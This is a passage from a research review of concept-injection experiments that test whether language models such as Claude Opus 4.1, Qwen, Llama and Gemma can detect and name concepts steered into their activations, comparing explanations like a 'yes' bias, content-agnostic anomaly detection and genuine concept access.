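### Lindsey's experiments on Claude

Lindsey (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept.

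Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey saw no false alarms from Anthropic's production models in 100 trials without injection. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose usual answer is "no".

Steering makes a model talk about the injected concept, and the model can then notice its own odd text. It therefore matters whether the model reports an injection before or after it mentions the concept. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the unrelated word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

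Naming the right concept is weaker evidence than it looks, even when the model has promptly answered "yes". Steering is still active while the model writes, so the right word may appear only because steering made it likely. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how easily this can happen. It supplied the "yes" and had two models fill in only the word. The injected word was the first choice in 49 of 101 cases for one model and 93 of 99 for the other. The paper rightly says that this doesn't show spontaneous detection.

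### What each explanation predicts

At least three explanations fit a model that says "yes" more often after an injection:

| Explanation | Unrelated questions | Wrong guesses | Questions about a different concept from the injected one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general push towards "yes" | Also shift towards "yes" | Unrelated to the injected concept | "Yes" as often as for the right concept |
| Detection of an anomaly without its content | Little or no shift | Unrelated to the injected concept | "Yes" as often as for the right concept |
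| Access to the particular concept | Little or no shift | Often close in meaning | Mostly "no" |

The answer could also differ between models, or between layers of the same model.

### A push towards "yes"

In one small model, the push towards "yes" accounts for the apparent detection of injected thoughts. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no". A strong injection in the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

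Lindsey's control might have missed a shift like this, because it counted answers instead of comparing scores. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and L is the difference between their scores, then

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L)

Raising L from −3 to 1 increases the probability of "yes" from 5% to 73%, but raising it by the same amount from −10 increases the probability only from 0.005% to 0.25%. If L starts that low for the question about breathing underwater, the model will therefore keep answering "no" even when injection raises L by 4.

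The forum post *Introspection or entropy* compares the scores in 14 open-weight models. On average, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions, although in individual models the two shifts differed by several points in either direction. Answers to questions where "yes" is obviously correct tended to shift towards "no", so injection seems to make models less certain rather than more agreeable.

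### Two large models and 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open-weight models, using 821 concepts. The results depended heavily on the layer. These are the lowest and highest rates, leaving out incoherent replies:

| | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms without injection |
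|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Thirty trials are too few to show that false alarms never happen. A model with a 9% false alarm rate would still have about a 6% chance of producing none in 30 trials. Even so, 9% is far below Qwen's best detection rate.

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the models detect that something unusual has happened but make up what it was.

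The wrong guesses are somewhat less informative than they seem. The language model that graded the answers was told to accept anything close in meaning, such as "hamburger" for "food", which is part of the reason the guesses marked wrong are unrelated to the injected concept. The low naming rates are better evidence because they stayed low despite this lenient grading.

Three further experiments separate detection from naming:

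- The researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the name of the concept. This improved naming more than detection at every layer.
- They stopped steering Qwen before it began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layer 50 and beyond.
- They measured when each guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 43 words on average when the injection was at layer 35.

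Many of the correct names therefore seem to come from steering that continues after the model has said "yes". But for injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering made no significant difference to mentions of the concept, so some information about it must have survived from the prompt.

### Hands, a cow and another model

Lederman and Mahowald found that injection did little to push the model towards "yes" on plain factual questions. They also looked at the scores for "yes" and "no" in the intermediate layers, where injection mostly favoured "no" on factual questions but strongly favoured "yes" on the question about injected thoughts, even in trials where the model finally answered "no". A drift towards uncertainty doesn't explain this difference.

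However, questions worded like the original one did produce false answers. With strong steering at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials. It also agreed in 16.3% of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, which it never did without steering. Both rates were lower than the rate for injected thoughts at the same layer.

The claims about hands may not result from bias alone. According to the prompt, the researcher might switch on a sensation of hands, so a model that detected an anomaly could reasonably have attributed it to that sensation. The cow question is a better control because its answer does not depend on the model's state.

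In another control, the researchers steered the model while asking whether a *different* model had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence either way, but at many injection layers it said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. It said "yes" clearly more often about itself only at some layers, mainly early ones.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap at those layers as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, its reports in the early layers also became rare. With a short prompt, its reports about another model became more common, though often still less common than its reports about itself. They think the remaining gap gives some support to direct access, but they are less confident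 than before.

### Choosing the concept from a shuffled list

A direct way to test whether a model can tell which concept was injected is to ask it about one that wasn't, as a commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* proposed. *Introspection or entropy* reports this test for 50 concepts. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a very different one.

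The best opposing evidence comes from Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the opening of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. After that, the injection could affect the model only through the stored results of its earlier processing. They then showed it a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. The correct answer was a digit that depended on the order, so a tendency to write the name of the injected concept, such as "death", would not help the model answer correctly.

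The answers were scored by mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about which concept was injected. Perfect answers would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and answers unrelated to the injected concept would score zero. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". These figures come from a reading two layers before the model's output, where the signal was strongest.

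A signal that indicated only that something was unusual could not produce these answers, so the model must have retained information about the concept. But it may not have recognised that the information came from an injection. Mentioning death in the conversation might also have made the model more likely to choose "death" from the list. Lederman and Mahowald raise this objection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it. The model also identified concepts best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance. A useful control would be to ask the model to choose any concept from the list and see whether it chooses the injected one just as often.

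Detection in this model also depended on the prompt. With a plain description of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the researchers added a text explaining how introspection might work, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Injection hardly changed the probability of "yes" for factual questions with obvious answers. For questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under some prompts this change was larger than for the question about injection.

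### Separate mechanisms for detecting and naming

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of Gemma3-27B that detect and name injected concepts. The model detected injections best in the middle layers. The researchers tested naming by supplying the "yes" for the model, and found that it improved as the injection moved towards the last layers.

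The team found "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates many earlier features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates and let the model answer "yes". When the team reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while naming of the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

The gates matter much more for detection than for naming, which is half of a double dissociation. Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with the concept's name provides something like the other half, although it changed the text rather than a component and used different models.

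Some evidence carriers respond to particular content, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal text. Because these different features suppress the same gates, it is hard to tell from a suppressed gate which concept was injected. Detection that starts with concept-specific features can therefore still end in a general response to disturbance.

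Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection is just the model being pushed towards answering "yes". Resetting the features that most favour "yes" had no meaningful effect. They then took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between each pair's vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If detection depended on a push along a single direction, at most one of the two should have triggered it, because reversing the vector would reverse the push.

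The gates complicate the earlier cases in this report, where a nonspecific response often reflected a flawed baseline or general damage. Here the response is real and causal, since it is rare without an injection, a push towards "yes" doesn't explain it, and changing the components behind it changes the answer. But it is mostly a response to the disturbance itself rather than to the particular concept injected.

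A low detection rate may mean that a model detects injections but doesn't report them. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Training to refuse may have taught the model to deny having thoughts. But the version of Gemma without any such training reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not one had occurred, so later training also seems to have made the reports informative.

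### How general is the disturbance?

Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were four times as long as the most effective concept vectors. Random vectors tend to disturb a model less than concept vectors of the same length, as the section on steering explained, so this low rate may not mean that the model detects meaningful concepts rather than disturbance. Reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. The words Opus 4.1 named in response to them followed no clear pattern.

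Models can sometimes locate an injection too. Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers had reflected only a push towards "yes", but Hahami and colleagues found that it could identify which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, and which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both results depended on injecting in the early layers. A push towards "yes" can't explain them, but salience could, because an injected sentence may stand out so much that the model would pick it for almost any question, such as which sentence is the most interesting.

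In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and told the model it was obsessed with a concept. When "injection" and "nothing" were the only options, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection. That could be a reasonable choice when neither option fits well, so the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

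Models that fail to make this distinction may still be capable of it, since ordinary training gives them little reason to learn it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, not trained for the task, could not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones (AUROC 0.5007). A probe on the same activations was 75% and 95.8% accurate in the two models whose interventions Ferrara had calibrated. A model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 200 new test runs.

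Ferrara's trained model only had to tell altered runs from untouched ones, which any sufficiently sensitive anomaly detector could do. Adding Singh and colleagues' odd prompts to the test would show whether this training teaches a model to recognise tampering with its activations or only makes it more sensitive to anything unusual.
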